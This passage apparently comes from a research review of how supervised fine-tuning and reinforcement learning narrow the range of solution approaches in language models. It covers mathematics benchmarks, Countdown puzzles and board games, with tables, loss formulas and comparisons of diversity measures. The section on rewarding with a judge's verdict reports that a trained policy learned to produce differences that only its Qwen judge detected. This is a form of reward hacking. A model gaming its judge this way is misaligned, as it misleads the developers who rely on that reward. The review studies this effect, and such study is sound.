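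| Training | Extra reward for | 3B, main run | 3B, mean of three runs | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 2.30 | | 1.96 |
| GRPO | nothing | 1.79 | 1.71 ± 0.09 | 1.76 |
| DQO | distance between embeddings | 1.85 | 1.69 ± 0.14 | 1.51 |
| DIVER | different text | 1.52 | 1.61 ± 0.09 | 1.52 |
| DIVER | different equations | 1.88 | 1.75 ± 0.12 | 1.57 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than its base model. The diversity rewards made no clear difference for the smaller model, and with the larger one all three variants used fewer approaches than plain GRPO. When Claude Sonnet 5 did the grouping, the trained models still used fewer approaches than the base model, but the order of the methods changed, so the small differences between them mean little. The figures come from 150 problems for which every version of the smaller model produced at least 16 correct solutions. This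 keeps the question set the same across versions but leaves out harder problems.

DIVER did raise the text diversity that it rewarded. To see where the gain came from, Lee and colleagues split average text distance into pairs with the same approach and pairs with different ones:

$$\text{TD} = \alpha\,\mu_{\text{same}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\mu_{\text{diff}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of pairs with the same approach, and the two $\mu$ terms are the average distances within each kind of pair. Between steps 25 and 100, 80.6% of the gain came from a rise in $\mu_{\text{same}}$, which means the model had mostly learned to write the same approach in more varied ways.

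Losing approaches can reduce accuracy when a model samples many solutions to a problem. In another experiment, the researchers prompted models to follow particular approaches and compared sets of 16 solutions that used either one approach or four. The expected accuracy per solution was the same in both cases. For Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, majority-vote accuracy rose from 45.0% with one approach to 57.4% with four, and Pass@16 rose from 69.3% to 77.0%. The gains were smaller when GPT-4o-mini had to generate the approaches itself: its majority-vote accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.8%.

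However, an alternative approach helps only if the model can carry it out. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one model on responses that each solved a problem in three different ways, and another on responses that each presented one approach in three formats. The first model was 11.7 percentage points more accurate on problems where the model could carry out several approaches. On problems where it could not carry out the alternatives, the difference was 3.5 points and not statistically significant.

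### Rewarding a model with the judge's verdict

Since the judge recognised approaches better than the older measures did, Lee and colleagues tried using a model judge to set rewards during training. They had a cheaper open model, Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, group the correct rollouts by approach. In the main version, each correct rollout in a group of size $n$ earned a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Eight correct rollouts would earn a total bonus of 2.83 if they all used the same approach, and 4 if they were split evenly between two.

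Lee and colleagues tried three reward formulas, and all three produced fewer approaches than plain GRPO according to GPT-5.2, which took no part in the training. With the $1/\sqrt{n}$ bonus, Cov@16 fell 38% by GPT-5.2's count, from 2.30 in the base model to 1.43, but only 18% by the Qwen judge's count, from 2.03 to 1.66. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Qwen before training, but fewer within the first few steps. Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to produce differences that only the Qwen judge detected.

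The gap between the judges supports that conclusion, but the reward also had little effect even with Qwen as the judge. Cov@16 ranged from 1.66 to 1.79 across the three formulas, compared with 1.70 for plain GRPO. The experiment covered only the 3-billion-parameter model, and a larger model or a stronger judge might give a different result.

### Choosing a measure

Operation sequences are a sensible choice for GSM8K if researchers compare only correct traces and count pairs. They are exact and take little compute, and strategy hardly varies on this dataset. Lee and colleagues looked for problems with at least three approaches that a small model could carry out. They found nine among GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, compared with about a third of MATH and almost half of OlympiadBench, a harder competition set. Their filter partly explains the low count, because it excludes problems with short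 solutions and treats a problem as having one approach if a single standard equation solves it. Even so, a fall in operation diversity on GSM8K mostly reflects changes in how a model arranges its arithmetic.

In harder mathematics, many steps are not arithmetic, and a list of operations would not distinguish a solution that uses Stewart's theorem from one that uses the law of cosines. Embeddings can process any text, but they are suitable only for detecting large changes because shared material and rewording also affect them. A language-model judge is the best available option for these problems, provided that researchers check its judgments against people's and don't use the same judge for training and evaluation. Using a judge for evaluation is affordable. Lee and colleagues paid about $7 to group one policy's solutions to 150 problems.

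Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give the judge less freedom by using a reference list of strategies. They compiled 217 families of strategies for 80 American competition problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. Two AI systems label the strategy in each model output, and people settle the difficult cases. Unlike grouping a model's own solutions, this method can also show which known strategies the model never uses. However, the human work required makes the method hard to apply to the many thousands of rollouts in a training run.

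Executable checks like those in ModeBench take little enough compute to use during training, and rewording a solution doesn't change their result. They only work on tasks where a program can identify each solution, which excludes most written mathematics. For Countdown and similar puzzles, they give the clearest evidence of whether a model has lost correct solutions.

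## How and why do traces become alike during supervised fine-tuning?

Traces become alike during supervised fine-tuning partly because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the example solutions, even after it has learned to produce them. The size of the effect varies a lot between experiments, depending on the data, the number of epochs and whether the model writes out its reasoning.

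### Fine-tuning on word problems and competition problems

Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on 30,000 examples from MetaMath, a dataset of reworded GSM8K and MATH training questions with solutions. Training lasted 10 epochs, or 1,710 steps. During this training, all three diversity measures fell for Gemma's GSM8K traces. Pass@1 kept rising for both models, while Pass@4 and Pass@32 peaked much earlier.

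The later decline in Pass@k was modest in the one comparison with exact numbers. For Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Pass@8 fell from 76.0% at the best checkpoint to 73.7% at the last, although another table attributes the best scores to Gemma. Dang and colleagues tuned the sampling temperature for these scores, which offsets some of the concentration. The three diversity curves come from one model on one dataset.

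The effect was weaker in a second experiment. Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114K, a collection of mathematics, science and programming questions with responses from the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They then tested the fine-tuned model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition. Answer diversity fell during training, but Pass@16 and Pass@32 kept rising, though more slowly from about the third epoch, while Pass@1 improved steadily.

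For this model, they reported only one of the three measures, answer diversity, which tends to fall whenever a model makes fewer mistakes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the traces themselves converged. Compared with the GSM8K experiment, the model was also larger, the questions were more varied, the example solutions were longer, and training ran for half as many epochs. Any of these differences could explain the milder result.

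### Why cross-entropy leads to high confidence

Suppose the training data contain several solutions to one question, and solution $j$ makes up a share $q_j$ of them. If the model gives solution $j$ the probability $p_j$, the average loss is

$$-\sum_j q_j \log p_j = H(q) + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the data. The KL divergence is zero when the model's probabilities match the shares in the data, so training on a varied set of solutions does not push the model to favour one of them beyond its share. But if the data contain only one solution, the loss is lowest when the model gives it probability 1.

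A softmax can approach a probability of 1 but never reach it, so training can always reduce the loss a little further. A solution with probability 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss, and one with probability 0.999 adds 0.001. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 requires the solution's score to rise by about 2.3 relative to the alternatives. These updates keep pushing the probabilities of the alternatives towards zero, even when the model already reproduces the solution almost every time.

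This argument covers the training questions, whereas the experiments measure diversity on new ones. Repeated epochs may explain why diversity falls on new questions too. In the first epoch, every example is new to the model. If half of the solutions to similar questions start with one method and half with another, the model minimises its expected loss by giving each method a probability of about 0.5. From the second epoch on, it can also lower the loss by memorising which solution belongs to which question. It may then also give one method a high probability on questions it has never seen. That would fit the finding by Cobbe and colleagues that diversity began to collapse after two epochs.

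Dang and colleagues use a linear classifier, which is much simpler than a language model, to show how growing confidence affects unseen examples. The classifier computes a score $\langle w, x \rangle$ for an input $x$ and converts it into a probability for one of two classes. They trained it on random points from two clusters in 1,000 dimensions. Once the weights $w$ classify every training point correctly, making $w$ longer without changing its direction raises the probability of every correct training label. Gradient descent therefore keeps lengthening $w$, and the probabilities move towards 0 or 1.

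The classifier then also becomes more certain of its mistakes on test points. Suppose the score initially favours the correct class by 1 on 80% of test points, and the wrong class by 1 on the other 20%. The correct class then has probability 0.73 on the first group and 0.27 on the second. Lengthening $w$ changes these probabilities as follows.

| Length of $w$ | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 99% |
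| 3 times as long | 77% | 88% |
| 10 times as long | 80% | 80% |

In the experiment, Pass@1 likewise improved while Pass@k fell. The classifier has only one correct output for each input, though, so it can illustrate overconfidence in wrong answers but not a language model's shift from one correct solution to another. Dang and colleagues say only that something similar "likely" happens in large reasoning models.

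### Overconfidence in a language model

The most detailed evidence on overconfidence in language models comes from Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on 12,000 MATH problems and tested it on 500 others. The model learned to give the answer directly, without a reasoning trace.

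| Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4000 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Over four epochs, Pass@1 rose by 3 percentage points while Pass@256 fell by more than 20. The pattern was similar in a 70-billion-parameter model, where Pass@256 fell from 68.8% to 44.2%, so greater size did not prevent the decline.

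However, high scores with thousands of direct answers partly reflect guessing. When Chen and colleagues tested the smaller model on AIME, it solved 80.5% of the problems within about 4,000 attempts after one epoch and 35.8% after four. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 98% of the problems in that many attempts. The drop shows that the model's guesses became less varied, but not that it became less able to solve the problems.

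Chen and colleagues also measured confidence directly, by recording the probability of the answer that the model gives to each test problem when it always picks the most likely token. These probabilities rose throughout training, and by the end only a small share of the model's very confident answers were correct. Drawing more samples from such a model helps little, because it mostly repeats the same wrong answer.

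Confidence is only a drawback if the model can't tell which of its answers are right. Suppose that on a large set of problems, the model's first-choice answer is correct 80% of the time and its second choice is correct the other 20%. If it gives its first choice probability $q$ and its second choice $1 - q$, its success rate with $k$ samples is

$$1 - 0.8\,(1-q)^k - 0.2\,q^k$$

With one sample, the best value of $q$ is 1. With two samples it is 0.8, with five it is 0.59, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of samples grows. With five samples, a model with $q = 0.59$ solves 98% of problems, while one that always gives its first choice solves 80%.

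On new problems of this kind, cross-entropy is lowest at $q = 0.8$, where the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Even a perfectly calibrated model would therefore be too confident for anyone who draws five samples. Overfitting increases the model's confidence further.

Two lemmas extend this reasoning to more than two answers. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the chances that the model's first and second choices are correct, and suppose the correct answer is among its top $m$ choices on at least a share $1 - \epsilon$ of problems. Chen and colleagues also assume that the answers the model ranks higher are at least as likely to be correct, which roughly held for their fine-tuned models. They prove that a policy which maximises Pass@k can give its first choice a probability of at most

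$$1 - \frac{m-1}{(m-1)^{\frac{k}{k-1}} \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1-\epsilon}\right)^{\frac{1}{k-1}} + 1}$$

and must give it at least

$$1 - \frac{(1-p_1+p_2)\,a}{1-p_1+p_2+p_2\,a}, \qquad a = \left(\frac{p_2}{p_1}\right)^{\frac{1}{k-1}}$$

Both bounds on the best confidence fall as the number of samples $k$ grows. For example, with $p_1 = 0.5$, $p_2 = 0.25$, $\epsilon = 0.25$ and $m = 2$, the best confidence lies between 0.57 and 0.67 for two samples, and between 0.29 and 0.52 for ten. As $k$ approaches 1, the lower bound approaches 1, so a fully confident model is best for someone who wants a single answer.

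Easy problems seem to contribute most to the overconfidence. At two points in the first epoch, Chen and colleagues calculated whether a small training step on new examples of each difficulty level would lower or raise a test loss based on Pass@256. After 11% of the epoch, examples of every difficulty lowered the loss. After 86%, the second-easiest level no longer lowered it, and the easiest raised it. The model had not yet seen these examples, so memorisation can't explain this result. The result fits the two-answer calculation, in which ordinary cross-entropy favours more confidence than is best when drawing many samples.

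### A loss that limits confidence

If the user plans to draw $k$ samples, training can aim directly at success within $k$ samples. Chen and colleagues call their version Direct Coverage Optimization (DCO). Where the model gives the example answer probability $p$, cross-entropy is $-\log p$ and the DCO loss is

$$\ell_{\text{DCO}} = -\log\left(1 - (1-p)^k\right)$$

Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

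$$F(k, p) = \frac{k\,p\,(1-p)^{k-1}}{1-(1-p)^k}$$

For $k = 1$ this factor is always 1, and the two losses are the same. For $k = 256$ it is 0.88 when $p$ is 0.1%, 0.21 when $p$ is 1%, and practically zero when $p$ is 5%. Training therefore stops raising an answer's probability once 256 samples are nearly certain to include it. Easy examples reach that point sooner, so they have less influence on the rest of training.

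On MATH with direct answers, DCO kept the model far less confident than cross-entropy did and improved Pass@k for large $k$. No single setting was best for every $k$. Models trained for 256 samples did better with about that many and worse with only a few, so the developer has to know in advance how many samples users will draw.

DCO is harder to apply to reasoning traces because many traces can lead to the same answer, and the probability of the answer is the sum of the probabilities of all those traces. Chen and colleagues estimated this sum by drawing 64 traces for each training problem, which took roughly ten times as much computation as the training step. They skipped any problem that the model already solved more than about 10% of the time. The table compares the two losses on MATH when the model learned from solutions with reasoning.

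| Epoch | Loss | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% |
| 1 | DCO | 5.0% | 34.2% | 55.3% |
| 3 | Cross-entropy | 9.0% | 41.6% | 61.7% |
| 3 | DCO | 8.3% | 42.6% | 63.1% |
| 5 | Cross-entropy | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% |
| 5 | DCO | 7.8% | 42.8% | 64.3% |

With cross-entropy, Pass@64 fell by only 0.8 points between the third and fifth epochs, about the size of the sampling error. Confidence in the most common answer also rose much less than it had with direct answers. One likely reason is that a trace has many more tokens than an answer, so samples have more chances to diverge even if the model is confident at each token. The steep declines with direct answers therefore don't reliably predict what happens when models write out their reasoning.

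Chen and colleagues also tried DCO on formal proofs, where a proof checker tests each step. With about 4,000 attempts per theorem, applying the factor $F$ to individual proof steps raised the success rate on the MiniF2F benchmark from 37.4% to 39.5% at best. Pooling the attempts of five models trained with different settings gave 43.6%, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary model with the same total number of attempts. Combining differently trained models therefore helped more than the new loss did on its own.

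### Diversity through the training of Olmo 3

Each experiment above used one round of fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3, whose developers released checkpoints after every stage of training. They compared 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summarization and story writing. They used 500 prompts for most tasks and drew 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. Their main measure was semantic diversity.

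The Think models' responses were scored without the reasoning, so the results can't show whether the reasoning traces became more alike. The base model's outputs still include any working it wrote, so part of the difference between it and the Think models could come from comparing different kinds of text.

Olmo 3 has three lineages. The Think models were fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models were fine-tuned to respond without such reasoning, using about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one, and finally reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of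 the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7% | 93% |

During the SFT stage of Think, semantic diversity fell by between 45% (on an instruction-following test) and 80% (on one of the summarization tasks), with a 64% fall on GSM8K. Sampling temperature can't explain falls this large. When Karouzos and colleagues lowered the base model's temperature from the recommended 1.0 to 0.6 and also changed top-p, its semantic diversity fell by only 11%.

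The 38% for Instruct should be read with care because its SFT stage started from the Think model, which had already been through SFT. Average diversity fell to 38% of the base level in the first round, then rose to 62% in the second. SFT can evidently increase diversity if the model starts out narrow and the new examples are more varied. DPO then removed most of that gain, and the two lineages ended at similar levels.

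Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths to the data, particularly Think's reliance on only two teacher models. That is plausible, but the two SFT stages also differed in their starting point and in whether the examples contained reasoning. A direct test would vary only the number of teachers.

The later stages also had mixed effects. On GSM8K, DPO raised the diversity of the Instruct model by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%. Reinforcement learning slightly increased the Think models' diversity on most tasks, perhaps because SFT had left little to remove. RL-Zero stayed close to the base model in both diversity and accuracy. Its variants got between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Its high diversity is therefore poor evidence that a model can become much more accurate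 without losing diversity.

#### Suppressing the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether responses are uniform because the models reason before answering. They gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, which made them answer at once. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, but semantic diversity barely changed, from 0.051 to 0.052. They conclude that removing the reasoning doesn't restore diversity on any task and that the narrowing is in the weights.

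Their numbers contradict the second part for summarization. For the final Think model, diversity about doubled on all three summarization tasks, for example from 0.161 to 0.323 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse. On CNN and *Daily Mail* news articles, the share of the Think model's summaries that a judging model preferred to the reference summary fell from 98% to 50%. On most of the other tasks, diversity changed little or fell, so the conclusion holds for mathematics and programming but not for every task.

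#### Fewer errors or fewer kinds of correct response

For tasks with automatic checks, Karouzos and colleagues computed semantic diversity over all 16 outputs and over only the correct ones. On GSM8K, diversity over all outputs fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, a drop of 0.121. Diversity over correct outputs fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085, or about 70% of the total. The remainder reflects the removal of errors.

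They report that narrowing among correct outputs accounts for a somewhat lower share in mathematics, between 57% and 64%. The share is 83% for following instructions, 38% for MBPP (a set of short programming tasks), and less than 10% for HumanEval (another programming benchmark). Most of the base model's variety on HumanEval came from programs that failed the tests.

These shares are approximate because the averages over correct outputs cover different questions for each model. But the fall from 0.135 to 0.050 is too large to attribute to fewer errors. It shows that correct written solutions became more similar in meaning, but embeddings also reflect wording, so we can't infer how many methods the model stopped using.

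### How much diversity must a model lose to become accurate?

A model that plays or answers at random has to give up some variety to improve. In board games, researchers can calculate how much, because a program can list every optimal move. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, used tic-tac-toe and three variants with larger or three-dimensional boards. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for up to 18 epochs, sampled eight moves in each of 200 positions per game, and measured the entropy of the moves.

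If a position has $n$ legal moves, $m$ of them optimal, and the model picks an optimal one with probability $p$, its entropy can be at most

$$H_{\max} = h(p) + p \log_2 m + (1-p) \log_2 (n-m)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. A model reaches this maximum by spreading its choices evenly among the optimal moves and evenly among the others.

In a game position with seven legal moves, three of them optimal, a player who chooses uniformly at random has an entropy of 2.81 bits. A perfect player who chooses evenly among the three optimal moves has 1.58 bits, and one who always makes the same optimal move has zero. Moving from random to perfect play therefore requires a loss of 1.22 bits, and losing the other 1.58 is avoidable.

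Fine-tuning on one optimal move per position left the model's entropy well below the maximum. In most runs entropy dropped sharply within the first few epochs, before accuracy was high, and the models that reasoned before moving ended up with almost none. Estimates from eight samples tend to understate entropy, so the even mix of three moves would appear to have about 1.4 bits on average instead of 1.58. This error is too small to explain values near zero, and therefore much of the loss of variety was not necessary for better play.

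Reasoning before the move also tended to narrow the choice. Entropy was lower with reasoning than without it in 21 of 24 comparisons, often with little or no gain in accuracy. Sha and colleagues suggest that a model starts with a weak preference for one move and then strengthens it while writing out reasons.

Sha and colleagues also trained models on all the optimal moves in each position, using the same positions and the same total number of examples. Models that reasoned kept considerably more entropy than those trained on one move per position, and were about as accurate on the training positions. Models that did not reason were often less accurate when trained on all the optimal moves. The single-move dataset was an extreme case because it always used the first optimal move on the solver's list, so a model could learn a fixed rule for choosing among equally good moves. Picking an optimal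 move at random for each position might have preserved more variety, but they did not test this.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports a related result for mathematics, from training a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on several styles of reasoning. The model concentrated on a few styles when they were spread across different problems, but did so much less when each problem came with traces in several styles. Variety across the dataset is evidently not enough to prevent this narrowing if the model sees only one solution to each problem.

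After SFT had narrowed the model's choice of moves, raising the temperature did little to widen it again. Sha and colleagues measured the entropy of whole games played without reasoning at three temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 added 0.73 to the base model's entropy but only 0.09 after SFT on single moves. Raising it further to 1.3 added 0.48 and 0.06, respectively. This is because a moderate rise in temperature barely changes the softmax's output when one move already has nearly all the probability. Going from a temperature of 1 to 1.3 lowers a move's probability from 0.8 to 0.74, but from 0.9999 to only 0.9992.

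## How much variety is lost during reinforcement learning, and where in the trace?

Reinforcement learning can remove most of the different solutions that a model could find earlier in training. In the most exact measurements, which used Countdown puzzles, a model's samples contained about a third of the valid solutions early in training and a ninth at the end. Most of the loss occurred at the start of the solution, where the model chooses its first number and operation. Other models lost much less, and the amount lost seems to depend heavily on how a model was trained before reinforcement learning.

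### Counting solutions in Countdown

Zhou and Li used a solver to measure solution coverage on Countdown puzzles in which the player must use each of three or four numbers exactly once. They trained Qwen2.5-3B using PPO without a KL penalty, and also tested public checkpoints from a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each checkpoint in the table, they drew 320 samples per problem, on 150 problems for PPO and 135 for GRPO.

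| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 25 | 0.005 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

In the PPO run, coverage rose before it fell. Fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs had the required format, so its low coverage is weak evidence of which solutions it could find. Zhou and Li therefore measure the loss from step 50. Between steps 50 and 275, Pass@1 rose 5.6-fold and coverage fell by 67%. Zhou and Li describe this rise in Pass@1 as more than fiftyfold, but that figure matches a rise measured from step 25. Step 50 has the highest coverage of any checkpoint in the table, so any other starting point would give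 a smaller loss.

In the GRPO run, Pass@1 rose 3.5-fold and coverage fell by 43%. Zhou and Li also tested intermediate checkpoints on 300 other problems, with 64 samples each, and found that the model became much more accurate before it lost coverage. Between steps 25 and 100, Pass@1 more than doubled, from 0.142 to 0.321, and coverage rose slightly, from 0.358 to 0.385. Coverage then fell to 0.258 by step 450, while Pass@1 reached 0.516.

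### Lost problems and lost solutions

Average coverage can fall because a model stops solving some problems, or because it finds fewer solutions to the problems it still solves. The PPO model solved 91 of the 150 problems at least once at step 50. At step 275 it solved 58 of those 91 and no others.

On these 58 problems, coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286 while Pass@1 rose from 0.117 to 0.737. The average problem had about 37 correct samples at step 50 and 236 at step 275. If the mix of solutions had stayed the same, the additional correct samples would have raised coverage, so the fall understates how much the model concentrated on its most common solutions.

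The other 33 problems account for slightly more than half of the overall fall in coverage, but the evidence from them is weaker. At step 275, none of the 320 samples for any of these problems contained a readable answer, and drawing up to 2,048 samples per problem produced no solutions. However, the test cut responses off at 256 tokens, while training had allowed up to 1,024, so the model may still have been searching for a solution when it reached the limit. In a separate experiment, Zhou and Li had the model continue from its own failed attempts without giving it any arithmetic. It reached a solution from 12% of the attempts on these problems, which suggests that it had not entirely lost the ability to solve them.

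The GRPO results don't have this weakness. The test allowed 1,024 tokens, and 94% of the outputs at step 450 had the required format, yet coverage fell considerably.

The sampling settings explain another part of the loss. Zhou and Li normally sampled at temperature 0.7 with a top-p threshold of 0.9. Removing the threshold raised coverage at step 275 from 0.108 to 0.138. The best of 20 combinations of settings, a temperature of 2.0 with a filter against very unlikely tokens, raised coverage to 0.194 but lowered Pass@1 to 0.238. Coverage was still far below the 0.337 measured at step 50 with the normal settings.

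### The first number and operation

To find where in the trace solutions disappear, Zhou and Li group the solutions by their first number and operation, a pair they call an entrance. For the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, the solutions (4 × 7) − (9 − 5) and (4 × 9) − 7 − 5 share the entrance "4 ×". Other entrances to this puzzle are "7 ×", "5 −" and "9 −". The 150 problems in the PPO test have 379 entrances that lead to a solution, or about 2.5 per problem.

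The probability of solving a problem $x$ through entrance $b$ is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{solve through } b \mid x) = P(\text{choose } b \mid x) \times P(\text{finish correctly} \mid x, b)$$

Suppose a model starts 1% of its traces with "5 −" and finishes half of those correctly. That opening then leads to a correct solution once in 200 samples. Even if the model always finished correctly, the rate would rise only to once in 100. So when a solution doesn't appear in the samples, the model may be unable to complete it, or may just rarely start it.

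#### Changes in probability before and after the first operation

The first test used 1,530 correct continuations written by the solver. Zhou and Li computed the probability that the PPO model gave each token at steps 25 and 275. They could use the earlier checkpoint because this test doesn't require the model to produce a readable answer. Between the two steps, the negative log-probability up to the first operator rose by 4.50 nats (natural-log units) per token, which makes a typical token about 90 times less likely. In the rest of the solution, it rose by only 0.28 nats per token, a factor of 1.3. In the GRPO run, the increases were 8.08 and 0.71 nats per token.

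The PPO increase per token was 16 times as large before the first operator as after it, but this opening is much shorter than the rest of the solution. Over whole continuations, the opening lost 8.5 nats and the rest lost 3.1, so the opening accounts for about three quarters of the total loss.

Some of this may reflect how the solver writes rather than the choice of entrance. The largest increase, 7.5 nats, came three tokens before the operator, while the token directly before the operator changed by only 0.9. Zhou and Li attribute the peak to the number that selects the entrance, but one would expect that number to come right before its operator. At step 25, the model gave the solver's token at the peak a probability of only about 0.02%, so the solver's text was unusual for the model from the start.

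#### Supplying the entrance

In the second, more direct test, Zhou and Li started the model's response with a phrase such as "Let me try: 4 *" and counted how often the model went on to a correct solution with that entrance. They tried up to two entrances per problem. The table shows the success rates.

| Text supplied | PPO, step 50 | PPO, step 275 | GRPO, step 25 | GRPO, step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
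| No entrance | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.056 | 0.104 |
| First number and operation | 0.113 | 0.212 | 0.131 | 0.188 |
| Complete first calculation | 0.102 | 0.276 | 0.143 | 0.225 |

At step 275 of the PPO run, supplying the first number and operation raised the success rate from 1.8% to 21.2%, while about 7% of all possible continuations from there reach the target. The success rate with this start supplied was nearly twice as high as at step 50, so training made the model better at finishing these solutions even though it became less likely to start them.

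The size of the improvement should be interpreted cautiously, though. The special prompt seems to have made the task harder for the PPO model. With that prompt but no entrance supplied, the model solved the puzzle by any route only 6% of the time, compared with 28.5% in normal use. In the GRPO run, supplying an entrance less than doubled the success rate for that entrance and lowered the rate of correct solutions by any route from 43.4% to 35.4%, so the model was better at finishing solutions it chose itself.

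Most of the success also came from three-number puzzles, where few decisions remain once the first number and operation are fixed. On the 82 four-number puzzles, the PPO model correctly completed only 4.9% of the supplied entrances.

After training, the model can still use many of the entrances it once used regularly but has abandoned, though most of the entrances it never chooses would be of little use to it. Zhou and Li identified 28 entrances that the PPO model chose at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. When given these entrances, the late model succeeded 53% of the time, about the same as the early one. It succeeded only 8.7% of the time when given entrances from a wider set of 276 that it never chose.

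### Mathematics benchmarks

No solver can list every way to solve an ordinary mathematics problem. For such problems, Zhou and Li reduce each trace to its sequence of calculations and report the distinct-trace rate, a form of operation diversity that ignores the order of terms in additions and multiplications. They also report the entropy of the first calculation, which doesn't increase just because traces are longer.

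Each model generated 64 samples per problem on six benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AMC23 and AIME24. The table shows averages across the benchmarks for models with 7 billion parameters. SimpleRL is a published set of models trained with RLVR directly from the base model. The distilled Qwen model was trained with SFT on outputs from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Pass@1 | Entropy of first calculation (nats) | Distinct-trace rate |
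|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base | 0.379 | 1.063 | 0.780 |
| Qwen2.5 SimpleRL | 0.510 | 0.744 | 0.444 |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.526 | 1.240 | 0.871 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | 0.447 | 1.189 | 0.770 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | 0.508 | 1.269 | 0.786 |
| Olmo 3 after RLVR | 0.613 | 1.137 | 0.763 |

Qwen's traces became much more alike during reinforcement learning. The distinct-trace rate fell from 0.780 to 0.444, and the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30%. In the 14-billion-parameter version, the entropy fell by 41%. With 256 samples per problem, the 7-billion-parameter base model wrote an average of 148.5 different sequences of calculations for each of 200 GSM8K problems, and the SimpleRL model wrote 22.0. On MATH500, the average fell from 158.9 to 25.2.

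These figures include wrong traces, so part of the fall is due to fewer errors. But correct traces also became less varied. On GSM8K, the entropy of their first calculation fell from 0.894 to 0.285 nats, equivalent to going from about 2.4 equally common first calculations to 1.3. The change was about the same size in the larger model.

In one GSM8K problem, Henry wants to bake twice as many cookies as last year. He bakes 15 more than he intended, drops 5, and has 110 left. A solver can find last year's number by working backwards (110 + 5 = 115, 115 − 15 = 100, 100 / 2 = 50) or by calling it $x$ and solving $(2x + 15) - 5 = 110$. The Qwen base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct traces. The SimpleRL model never did so in 64 samples, and 53 of its traces used the equation. Olmo 3 worked backwards in one trace after SFT, eight after DPO, and six after reinforcement learning, when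 all 64 of its answers were correct.

#### Is the opening still the main place where traces narrow?

Longer solutions leave more room for later differences, so the Countdown result might not apply to them. Zhou and Li took traces written by the Qwen base model and the SimpleRL model and compared the probabilities both models assigned to the same text. On all six benchmarks, the models' preferences for their own traces differed more before the first complete calculation than after it, by 0.19 to 0.34 nats per token. The difference was spread over the early part of the trace rather than concentrated at a single token, so the pattern resembles the one in Countdown but is less sharp.

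They also supplied first calculations that the base model had used but the SimpleRL model had never used in 64 samples. The SimpleRL model then answered correctly 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500, almost the same as its averages over all the supplied calculations. Starting from these calculations was evidently no harder for it than starting from the ones it still used. However, the benchmarks check only the final answer, and the model may have written the supplied calculation and then gone back to its usual method.

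### Why Olmo 3 seems to keep its diversity

Two studies of Olmo 3 measured different things. One found that the distinct-trace rate stayed near 0.77 at every stage, while Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think models kept only 38% of the base model's semantic diversity.

| | Karouzos and colleagues | Zhou and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Text compared | Final response, without the reasoning | Calculations in the whole trace |
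| Measure | Average distance between embeddings | Share of different calculation sequences |
| First checkpoint | Base model | Model after SFT |
| Change during SFT | −62% for Think | Not measured |
| Change after SFT | −4%, then +4% of the base level for Think | From 0.770 to 0.786, then 0.763 |

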